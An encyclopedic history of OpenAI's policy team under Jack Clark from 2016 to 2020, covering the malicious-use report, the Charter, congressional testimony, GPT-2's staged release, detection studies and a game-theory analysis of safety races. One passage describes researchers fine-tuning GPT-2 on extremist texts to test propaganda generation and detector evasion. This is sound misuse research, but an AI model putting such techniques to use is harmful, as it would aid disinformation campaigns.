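# OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, 2016 to 2020, and the departure to Anthropic

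## How the policy team formed and chose its work, 2016 to early 2020

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated aim is for everyone to benefit from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Between 2016 and 2020 Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, built a policy team there that studied the effects of AI on society, advised colleagues on releases and spoke to governments. The team took part in the release of GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), two language models, which are trained to predict text and can therefore write it. It also worked on verifiable claims, which are statements by an AI developer that outsiders can check with evidence. At the end of 2020 Clark, the researcher Dario Amodei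 and several colleagues left and went on to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Miles Brundage later headed OpenAI's policy research, which was separate from its work with governments.

Most accounts of the team come from its own members, who spoke either as OpenAI employees at the time or, years later, as employees of a competitor.

### A journalist joins a laboratory

The policy team came to work on the question of when a laboratory should hold something back, which OpenAI's founders had raised before the team existed. In November 2015, Sam Altman wrote to his fellow founder Elon Musk about the planned nonprofit. The emails, which OpenAI has since published, include a proposal to require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. In public, OpenAI emphasized openness. The new laboratory committed to sharing its research,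 code and patents, as the newsletter article *OpenAI Under Fire* recounts, and Musk, Peter Thiel and others pledged $1 billion.

Clark joined OpenAI in August 2016. Roush (2016), in *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company*, reported on August 16 that he had left Bloomberg News the week before. He had spent two years there covering companies such as Oracle and Dell, then Google and AI, and had previously worked for The Register and ZDNet. His degree was in English literature. OpenAI announced him as Strategy and Communications Director, who would help with "community outreach, policy, communications, and strategy". In the same announcement, it introduced Amodei, who came from Google Brain and was a main co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents in machine learning.

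Clark's work had shifted to policy before his title changed. A biography that the US House of Representatives published for a hearing in April 2018 lists him as strategy and communications director but gives his focus as "AI policy and strategy". By then he sat on a think tank's task force on AI and national security, helped run Stanford's AI Index, which tracks progress in the field, and wrote Import AI, a weekly newsletter with more than ten thousand readers. He was Policy Director by February 2019, when he recorded the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2.

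### The report on malicious use

Two documents from early 2018 set the direction of the team's work. The first, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), examines how to forecast, prevent and mitigate the deliberate use of AI to harm others. It grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, attended by specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Clark is third among its 26 authors, who are listed in order of contribution. Amodei and Michael Page, also at OpenAI, were co-authors. Brundage was still at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

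*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* begins its argument with the nature of the technology. AI is dual-use, meaning that the same systems and knowledge serve good and bad ends, and researchers often cannot enable one without the other. A program that searches software for flaws helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them. Trained systems are also cheap to run and easy to copy. The paper's main example is spear phishing, fraud by messages tailored to a particular victim. It works better than bulk phishing, but somebody skilled has to research each target, so attackers have had to choose between quality and volume. Software that does the research and writing reduces this tradeoff. The technology also spreads quickly. Hardware may be expensive, but other groups were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks, often with access to the original source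 code.

For OpenAI the awkward part was what followed about openness. If publishing everything by default also equips attackers, researchers might sometimes delay or withhold a result, as computer security researchers do until a developer has fixed a flaw. Brundage and colleagues put this as a question for study and offered some mechanisms:

- assessing risk before publication in sensitive areas;
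- sharing some results only among trusted organisations;
- "central access", in which customers use a system on its owner's computers without receiving its technical details.

The last of these resembles the API that OpenAI chose for GPT-3. An API lets outsiders use a model without receiving its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

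The authors hedged all this heavily. They stressed the benefits of openness, warned that companies might use talk of misuse as a cover for commercial secrecy, and asked anyone who adopted new practices to explain their reasons publicly. They did not think secrecy would stop a determined adversary, since well-resourced actors can steal code, but they thought restraint, combined with better security and earlier warnings, could reduce the risk from less capable attackers. Their evidence was mostly reasoning from early demonstrations, along with invented scenarios that they did not present as forecasts. They had no measurements of how much harm withholding a result would prevent, and they acknowledged many disagreements among themselves.

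"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" made four firm recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, the field should borrow proven practices from areas such as computer security, and more kinds of people should join the discussion. The first two responded to a worry from the workshop that officials lacked technical understanding while researchers avoided the subject for fear of tarnishing their field or inviting premature regulation, and that each problem made the other worse. Clark spent much of the next two years working on this gap between officials and researchers.

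The report left out accidents, mass unemployment and a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers. The second document included the race to the bottom.

### The OpenAI Charter

The Charter is a short statement of principles that OpenAI published in spring 2018. Its best-known promise is that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

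The Charter's clause on publishing mattered most for the policy team's daily work. OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This gave the team something of a mandate, because somebody would have to work out which research to hold back and on what grounds. The Charter also limited what policy work could be at OpenAI, since policy staff would be advising an organisation committed to building the technology they worried about. It held that the laboratory had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to influence AGI's effects, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

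The Charter's drafters are not publicly known. OpenAI says only that the strategy was refined over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. The malicious use report probably had some influence, because three OpenAI employees had signed it only weeks before the Charter appeared, and the Charter's publishing clause closely matches the report's argument. Nobody has documented that influence, however. Clark promoted the Charter by attaching its full text to his testimony before Congress on 18 April 2018 and recommending that other private companies make similar public commitments.

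### Who joined, and on what terms

Brundage, who had been writing about AI, joined OpenAI in 2018 from a postdoctoral post at Oxford. He had a doctorate from Arizona State University in the human and social dimensions of science and technology, and had worked briefly at the US Department of Energy. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published when he left in October 2024, he wrote that he had been there for over six years and had started as a research scientist on the Policy team. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, was his colleague by February 2019.

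Irene Solaiman joined with a master's degree in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School and had worked on AI ethics and privacy as a student fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. An undated OECD profile, *Irene Solaiman*, lists her research background as social impact and fairness analysis and describes her as leading public policy at OpenAI, which may be a later post than the one she was hired for. Cullen O'Keefe's start date is the best documented. In *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA* (2020), an online question session, he wrote that he had been a research scientist on the team since August 2019, three months after he graduated from Harvard Law School. He too had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, as an intern in 2018.

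After the GPT-2 project, Clark said he looked for people who combined an "idiosyncratic specialism" with verifiable interest in, and intuitions about, the technical side of AI. The team's specialisms then included the long-term ethics of transformative AI, the geopolitics of computing power, how generative models represent people, and "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A doctorate was welcome but not necessary, and someone with no degree but a verifiable record in industry would do equally well. Technical familiarity was required because members spent much of their time embedded with technical teams, as they had on GPT-2 throughout 2019.

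The rule affected what the team worked on, because specialists hired for their differences will to some extent work on what each already knows. There was still a common thread, since both Brundage and O'Keefe had ties to the Oxford institute whose researchers did much of the malicious use report. O'Keefe also described himself as an enthusiastic member of the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and takes long-term risks from AI seriously.

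### Three kinds of work

In January 2020, O'Keefe sorted the team's work into three kinds: internal advocacy to help OpenAI meet its own policy goals, published research on AI policy, and public and private advocacy with governments, companies and others outside OpenAI. He spent most of his time on the first two, reading the literature, drafting papers, collecting comments and meeting colleagues from other parts of the company. When asked what he would tell the US president about AI safety, he said he had not thought much about it because he was more focused on research and industry advocacy than on government. His one suggestion was an explicit antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on safety.

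Clark handled most of the team's contact with government. He told 80,000 Hours that he spent perhaps half his time talking to people as a "translator", while Brundage and Askell produced many of the underlying ideas and only occasionally briefed officials themselves. He thought technology companies usually send a lobbyist or former politician who has to relay questions to an engineer at head office, which leaves both sides poorly informed. He preferred to tell policymakers directly where the technology might go over the next four to five years, because, he said, they plan over about that period and rarely hear a coherent technical account of it. Clark also wanted AI researchers to talk to armed forces. He recognised that useful information could leak to militaries, but thought that if the field treated them purely as adversaries, it would have no influence on safety once they deployed autonomous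 weapons.

Brundage gave the clearest argument about priorities. People in AI policy had long divided themselves between near-term problems, such as bias, and the long-term risks of AGI. He called the distinction "super overblown" and admitted that he had helped to spread it. Both camps faced similar questions about publication norms (shared expectations about which results, code and models researchers make public, and when), the role of governments and collective action. The same laboratories and officials would often have to act on both sets of problems, possibly by taking the same steps, such as building links between laboratories or managing computing power. His argument depended on AI's importance growing gradually, because work on current systems would teach little about later ones if AI stayed unimportant until it suddenly became overwhelming. Brundage thought the evidence increasingly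 pointed to a more gradual path. This conclusion was also convenient for a team inside a laboratory, because it meant that work on each new model was practice for the next.

None of this shows how the team settled disagreements or how often its advice changed a decision. Members described their own roles publicly while OpenAI employed them. The one detailed story of internal conflict from the early years became public only in 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported it in The New Yorker. The blogger thezvi quotes their account at length in *OpenAI #16*. Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman reportedly responded by proposing that OpenAI instead play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* dates this "countries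 plan" to 2017. Clark told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman's goal was "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation had to fund OpenAI and refusing became dangerous.

Executives dropped the plan after several employees talked of quitting. Hedley believes the prospect of losing staff influenced Altman more than the danger of a war. If he is right, policy advice worked here only because employees were ready to quit. Brockman says he was not serious, and OpenAI called this description of the discussions "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. Clark now works for a competitor, though the reporters also relied on documents from the time. Some retellings call him policy director during the episode, but if the 2017 date is correct, he took that role slightly later.

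### What Clark asked of Congress

Clark's testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2018 shows the team's priorities more clearly. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) covers ethical norms, the workforce, and the measurement and forecasting of AI.

Clark's case for norms drew directly on the malicious use report. He argued that because AI capabilities come as software that spreads widely, runs on ordinary hardware and is developed worldwide, traditional controls "don't seem to apply". Developers should therefore learn to view their own work as an attacker would, and be cautious about releasing anything that others could trivially repurpose. He added that norms the field had already settled could later become templates for law. He asked for more regular dialogue between researchers and officials, and offered to help run a workshop in Washington on malicious use. As evidence that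 norms work, he cited research on bias, where public exposure of flaws had usually led companies to fix them. This gives his argument some support, but fixing an embarrassing flaw costs a company much less than withholding a valuable system, which was the kind of restraint the malicious use report was concerned with.

Clark's workforce requests were more conventional. He wanted more funded doctoral places (including for students from abroad), money for university spin-outs, and retraining for workers. He pointed to Berkeley, which admitted 13 of 474 applicants for AI doctorates in 2011 and 46 of 2,229 in 2018. On measurement, he proposed more government competitions and a single agency to lead the assessment of AI, suggesting the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for the role. He also raised the possibility of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised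 the government on technology until 1995.

He testified twice in June 2019, now as Policy Director. The first hearing, before the House intelligence committee, concerned deepfakes, realistic fake media made with AI. In the *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) for that hearing, he presented OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 as a prototype for new norms, in particular staged release, which means publishing successively larger versions of a model and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. He asked for shared ways to measure how good synthetic media had become, public education about AI, and continued funding for research on detecting fakes. He thought large-scale regulation might come later, but that governments first had to know what they were responding to.

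Two weeks later, in the *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) for the House science committee, Clark asked for a government "bias test suite" to check systems on sale or in use, more openness about which AI systems federal agencies buy, and more research money. He also wanted a publicly funded equivalent of weather forecasting for AI. An OpenAI analysis had found that the computing power behind notable AI systems had grown 300,000-fold in six years, compared with the 12-fold rise expected under Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer hardware. Clark warned that weaknesses would grow along with the systems unless algorithms and governance improved. His proposals applied Brundage's view of near and distant problems, since testing for bias today and forecasting future capabilities both require a government that can measure AI.

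Measurement is the only request made in all three testimonies. It committed OpenAI to very little, which may have made it easier to ask for. In a footnote to his science committee testimony, Clark explained that he could be blunt because OpenAI deployed no commercial products and so had no business for regulators to interfere with. OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm a few months earlier, and within a year of the testimony it was offering GPT-3 through an API.

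### Hao's profile

In February 2020 MIT Technology Review published the first long critical profile of OpenAI, which the journalist Karen Hao wrote after three days at its office and nearly three dozen interviews. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) opened with the staff's annual vote on when AGI would arrive; half of them bet on it arriving within 15 years. Hao mainly argued that OpenAI's private conduct did not match its public statements. She wrote that competition and the need for money had reduced its transparency, and that her interviewees' accounts suggested it was "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image, and retaining the loyalty of its employees". Many interviewees insisted on anonymity, some because they feared retaliation. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public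 benefits* (2020) highlighted the "quasi-religious quality" that the Charter had taken on.

Image mattered to the policy team because it wanted to change how other laboratories published, and it needed their researchers' trust to do so. Clark had also come to OpenAI to run communications and policy together. Musk, who had stepped down from OpenAI in 2018, responded to the profile by calling for more transparency and for regulation. He added that his confidence in Amodei "for safety is not high", as Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism* reported.

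Readers in the effective altruism community disagreed about the Technology Review article in a forum thread, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*. The person who started the thread agreed with the AI researcher Rao Kambhampati, a past critic of OpenAI, that the article had the tone of a hit piece but revealed nothing to justify it. Another reader thought it was fair to say that the name OpenAI leads people to expect openness, whatever the Charter says, and that the lab's announcements read as hype. That reader agreed with the decision not to release GPT-2 in full at once, but thought OpenAI had presented it with an air of "too dangerous and powerful to release" and had lost trust among the researchers it most needed to persuade.

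## The staged release of GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI developed GPT-2 during 2018. The fullest account of how it decided to hold the model back comes from two staff members, identified by the pseudonyms Cameron and Robin. They spoke to a doctoral researcher at Oxford in 2020 and 2021, in a series of 42 interviews.

### Inside the laboratory

Cameron, a senior member of OpenAI, said that almost all its release decisions began with many employees playing with a new system. He and his colleagues described GPT-2 to people as something like deepfakes for text and asked whether that was worrying. Most people, including Cameron, were confused. But many were alarmed when they saw samples, and some told him not to release it before the US midterm elections in November 2018. The model kept improving during training. Around the turn of the year, while in an airport, he used it to generate false stories about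 Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted them to colleagues, noting which had come out on the first attempt, and the alarm grew.

Fear of misuse was only part of the motive. Cameron said that withholding the model was "also a symbolic thing", a deliberate break with the default of publishing everything, and Robin agreed that it was partly symbolic. They reasoned that progress was fast and getting faster, so the field had to start changing its publication norms while the stakes were low if it was to be ready in five years, when the norms would matter. The malicious use report had raised the question a year earlier, and the Charter had predicted less publishing. One of the report's authors at OpenAI said in the same interviews that acting on norms was harder than talking about them.

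Google researchers added urgency on 29 January 2019 with a blog post about Transformer-XL, a design related to GPT-2's. The post listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the design's exciting applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded that the subject would soon become public anyway, that Google would not try an unusual kind of release, and that OpenAI should frame the discussion first. Holding back GPT-2 would also achieve little once somebody else had published an equivalent model.

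These recollections date from a year or more after the event. Cameron's account is still easier to believe because the motives it gives, making a gesture and getting in ahead of Google, are not especially flattering.

### From partial to staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on eight million web pages. OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a version with less than a tenth as many parameters. It withheld the training code, the dataset and the weights of all larger versions. It feared that people would use them to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post abusive or fake content on social media, and produce spam and phishing messages. The seven authors, who included Clark, Brundage and Dario Amodei, called the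 decision an experiment, admitted that they were not sure it was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. They gave no schedule for releasing the larger versions.

In May, OpenAI set out a plan in an update to the post. It introduced the term "staged release" and called the larger version released with the update the next step, which made February's partial release, in retrospect, the first step in a series. Brundage was the update's first listed author, and Clark and Askell were also listed. OpenAI said it had considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, what uses it had seen so far, and how much demand there was for good uses.

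| Date | Largest public version | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| 20 August 2019 | 774 million | Report on social impacts, template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

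OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million; the table uses its later figures.

### Nine months of tests

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) sets out what OpenAI and its partners learned during the delay. Its first four authors are Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and Askell. Researchers at Cornell and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies contributed their own studies as appendices.

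Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested how credible people found GPT-2's text. In their first study, GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article, and a person picked the three or four most readable results from 20 attempts by each size of the model. Readers judged the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time. The two larger models scored around 75%, which was not significantly different from the real article's score. In its August post, OpenAI quoted a wider gap for one group of readers, 72% for GPT-2 against 83% for the Times.

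Because picking a model's best attempts makes it look better than it is, the second study skipped that step. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each size of model from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. Readers often noticed mistakes but excused them because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought a machine had written the story.

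The small gain in credibility between the two largest models made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. But that comparison was likely to favour release, because credibility had risen more with the 774-million-parameter model, which was already public. The second study also used only one news story and had no genuine article for comparison.

Detection became harder as the models grew. OpenAI first tried a simple classifier based on the frequency of words and word pairs. On an even mix of human and machine text, it was 88% accurate for the smallest model's output and 74% for the largest's. Limiting the models to their 40 most likely next words, which makes text more predictable, raised those figures to 97% and 93%. A stronger detector, adapted from the language model RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the full GPT-2. Its accuracy depended heavily on the word-selection setting used to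 generate the text, and a detector trained on one setting sometimes did no better than chance on another. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy to catch a good share of synthetic text with very few false alarms. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgment and with metadata, such as how fast an account posts.

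For the bias tests, OpenAI staff gave the two largest models short openings about a criminal, a victim, a police suspect or God, and sorted at least 100 completions of each by hand. The models mostly described criminals as men and suspects as "white" or "black". Male victims tended to suffer shootings, beatings and stabbings, while female victims suffered more sexual and domestic violence. Completions about God usually described the Christian God. Given a Bangla sentence about eating two bananas a day, the 774-million-parameter model mostly produced unrelated English or strings of characters that did not form words. The full model produced Bangla more often, though seldom coherently, and this was the only significant difference between the two sizes. The staff thought some of the patterns might reflect American crime statistics or the make-up of the English-language web. They called the work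 preliminary and noted that the field had no standard way of measuring bias.

The Middlebury team, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, examined whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 for propaganda. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts, then used each copy to generate about 50 passages beginning with the same phrase about the greatest danger facing the world. Keyword and topic analyses distinguished the four ideologies fairly well, although one passage from the white supremacist model attacked Christianity for several lines. An existing detector missed most of the generated text. However, it almost never misclassified human writing as machine-generated, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would be grounds for suspicion. The team showed that adapting the model was technically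 feasible but did not test whether the results would persuade anyone, and a survey of readers was still only planned.

OpenAI also monitored forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Most of the people it found discussing misuse of GPT-2 had little technical understanding, and it saw no sign that they were writing code for it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed it to media coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's own warning may have drawn some of the interest. OpenAI's finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" is mostly evidence about amateurs, because state-backed groups and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. They also knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

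### The critics

Some critics suspected that the staged release was a publicity stunt. Journalists had tried a demonstration of the model while most researchers could not (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). A laboratory that calls its model dangerous is also claiming that it is powerful, and many academics already thought that company laboratories took too much credit for small advances. On one standard test of predicting Wikipedia text, GPT-2 had improved the record from 18.3 to 17.48 (lower is better), and a researcher joked on Twitter that a gain of 0.8 had apparently made it dangerous. But OpenAI was worried about the coherence of the generated passages, and GPT-2 was clearly ahead in that respect. Cameron's account partly supports the critics, because OpenAI did want to shape the public discussion. But it also wanted other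 laboratories to change how they published, and it had been open about its doubts.

Other researchers objected that they could not study the model's risks without access to it. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington thought that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because defenders would have no way to counter adversaries who built their own. In under two months his team built GROVER, a model designed to write fake news, and turned it into the detector that Middlebury used, which recognised GROVER's own articles with 92% accuracy. Zellers and his colleagues argued that this result was a reason to release large models. Solaiman and colleagues replied that release also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. Robin added that AI researchers could help with detection but had little idea how someone might use a language model to bring down a government, and that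 OpenAI was consulting disinformation specialists about that.

OpenAI partly addressed this through partnerships that gave Cornell, Middlebury, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin access to the unreleased versions, on terms that favoured OpenAI. Under the standard agreement, partners had to submit a manuscript for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access in a staged release, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported unflattering results.

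Limited access also encouraged copying. OpenAI offered Zellers's group remote use of a smaller version of GPT-2, without the weights or any control over how it generated text. The group decided it could not do its research that way and built GROVER.

### Copies and coordination

The release plan could work only until another group published an equivalent model. OpenAI had said in February that some researchers could reproduce its results, and hoped its approach would limit how many initially did. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The method was in the published paper and the training text came from the public web, so the main obstacle was computing power, which Google was giving researchers for free, apparently to promote its own chips.

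Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours of his vacation making a copy of GPT-2. He had more or less given up for lack of memory when Google offered him better hardware. He estimated that the computing he used was worth around $43,000. In June he announced that he would publish the model unless someone changed his mind. Clark and some of the GPT-2 researchers talked to him the next day, and Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had publicly, mentioning Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risks more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards publishing.

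Then a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, tried a different argument, based on precedent. He accepted much of the critics' case and thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but he said laboratories needed to be able to take their time over a release without others undercutting or mocking them. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private. It later proved weaker than he had believed.

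Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, had wanted to study GPT-2 but had not been given the model. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774 million parameter version, they put a 1.5 billion parameter copy online. In their tests it scored slightly worse than OpenAI's unreleased model of the same size but better than any version OpenAI had made public. The project used about $500,000 worth of free Google computing, most of it on unsuccessful variants, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. They had emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice and received no reply.

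In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that was easier to steer towards a chosen style. Salesforce first worked through a list of questions from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, but did not contact OpenAI's policy team. The GROVER team had initially shared its largest model only with researchers who emailed. That month it released the model publicly, saying that similar ones were now public.

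Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, a start-up committed to open source, said that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought the danger of fake news was overstated, but released only a small version of its model out of respect for OpenAI's judgment. The chipmaker NVIDIA published code for training a model of 8.3 billion parameters but withheld the weights, a decision Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. Companies can withhold models more easily than universities because their managers review papers before publication, while a university department has little power to stop a student from posting a model online.

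About six months passed before anyone could download a rough equivalent of the full model. The delay depended on persuading people one at a time, and OpenAI often did not know whom to persuade. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they had largely failed to find out how far other replication efforts had got, because laboratories keep unpublished work private. OpenAI released the full model in November. It said it had kept to its plan, even though larger models were already available, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

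Staged release remained in use after GPT-2, with the same weakness. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion. The company offered hosted access before it published the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

### Later judgments

By 2020, Clark was partly critical of the decision. In Weights & Biases' *Jack Clark — Building Trustworthy AI Systems*, a podcast interview, he said that OpenAI had made "a classic error" by worrying more about later versions of the technology than about the one it had. There had been relatively little misuse, and people had found good uses that OpenAI had not expected, such as AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the model acts as game master. He would still stage the release, but would do more of the research on bias and malicious use before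 releasing the first model. He also defended the episode as practice, because he thought that within five to seven years such capabilities would need careful, standardised treatment.

By 2024 Clark was at Anthropic, and a GPT-2-class model cost about $20 to train. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's essay looking back on the release. Clark still believed that well-founded predictions of risk eventually come true, but thought that people in the field had a poor record of judging when, on what scale and how severely. That is a serious problem for anyone who uses an imagined future risk to justify a policy today. After two years of selling access to GPT-3 and other models through its API, OpenAI similarly wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

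Clark also drew a lesson about regulation, warning that governments seldom give back powers once they have them. Burget (2024), in *GPT2, Five Years On*, quotes his preference for a few ideas that are "robustly good in all futures" over a confident bet on one future. He still supported the original announcement's request that governments monitor AI's capabilities and spread. By then he worked for a company that new government powers would affect, but he had been asking for measurement since 2018.

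OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* reopened the argument in March 2025. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. It said that, on that view, safety lessons come from treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and gave GPT-2 as its example. (*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes a version with "disproportionate" instead of "outsized".) OpenAI said it now believed in "iterative deployment", releasing a series of systems and learning from how people use each one.

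Brundage, who had left OpenAI five months earlier, accused it of rewriting history. Nolan reports that he called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and said it had foreshadowed that approach. He said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. He added that none of this had rested on the idea that AGI would come suddenly. He worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep shipping unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

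Brundage has the stronger argument about motives. The February 2019 announcement concerned malicious use and publication norms and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. OpenAI staff did treat GPT-2 as practice for more dangerous systems, but Cameron assumed several years of rapid progress in which norms could develop. "100% consistent" is too strong, though, since OpenAI did not describe an incremental plan until May. OpenAI's claim that it was more cautious than GPT-2's capabilities warranted is close to what Clark had said in 2020, while he was still its policy director.

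## Cooperation, verifiable claims and GPT-3, mid-2019 to 2020

The policy team had learned from GPT-2 that one laboratory's caution lasts only as long as its competitors go along with it. In July 2019, midway through the model's staged release, three OpenAI staff members published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which examined why companies that would all prefer safer systems might still build risky ones. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, also worked at the University of Toronto.

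### Why competitors might cut corners

In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products. Askell and colleagues thought all three were weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge how risky a complex model is, and often its developers cannot either. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, such as defendants whom a biased tool rates as dangerous. Regulators would need detailed technical knowledge, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another.

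Competition adds to this. Testing takes time, and a company that delays may lose out if the first to market gets the customers, the data and the scarce staff. When one company cuts its testing to get ahead, its rivals have a reason to do the same. Once they all have, their competitive positions are roughly unchanged, but their systems are riskier. This is a collective action problem, because everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet each expects to gain by not cooperating. Cooperation here means only that companies maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety. They can and should still compete over everything else, since customers benefit from price wars and antitrust law forbids many agreements between rivals.

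Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate: it trusts the others to cooperate, everyone gains a lot if all are careful, it loses little if it alone is careful, it gains little by exploiting a careful rival, and it loses a lot if no one is careful.

In this example, companies A and B each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly or rush it out. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's, and the figures are invented.

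| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A rushes** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 by rushing, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had tested. Trust does not help here, because A would rush even if it were certain that B would test.

Now suppose that fines and lost customers reduce the payoff for rushing alone from 8 to 5. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 6*p* to A and rushing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should test if *p* is above two-thirds. If the companies also share safety research, raising the payoff for testing alone from 0 to 1, the threshold falls to one-half. In both cases, A's decision depends on what it can find out about B.

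Following the same logic, the paper suggests correcting mistaken beliefs about risks and rivals, doing joint research, opening more of AI development to oversight, and rewarding high standards or punishing low ones.

How much of this applies to real AI companies depends on whether being first is worth much. The paper concedes that it may not be, since later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes. It also treats companies as caring only about profit, which it does not accept as true, in order to examine a bad case. Modelling a single round of play makes the outlook worse still, because companies that interact repeatedly can build trust and retaliate. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that each company can tell what the other did, since an outsider can rarely see whether a laboratory has tested its system properly.

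The paper has no data on how much AI companies cut safety work under pressure. Its best evidence on remedies comes from other industries. American nuclear operators inspect one another through an industry body that is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's equivalent. One likely reason is that the nuclear body works with a government regulator that can impose penalties. If so, agreements between AI companies would probably need government backing too.

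### Making promises checkable

Companies that cannot see inside one another's laboratories have to rely on what each says about itself. By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a developer was following its own. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) contrasted this with air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, technology and institutions that surround flying rather than on the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

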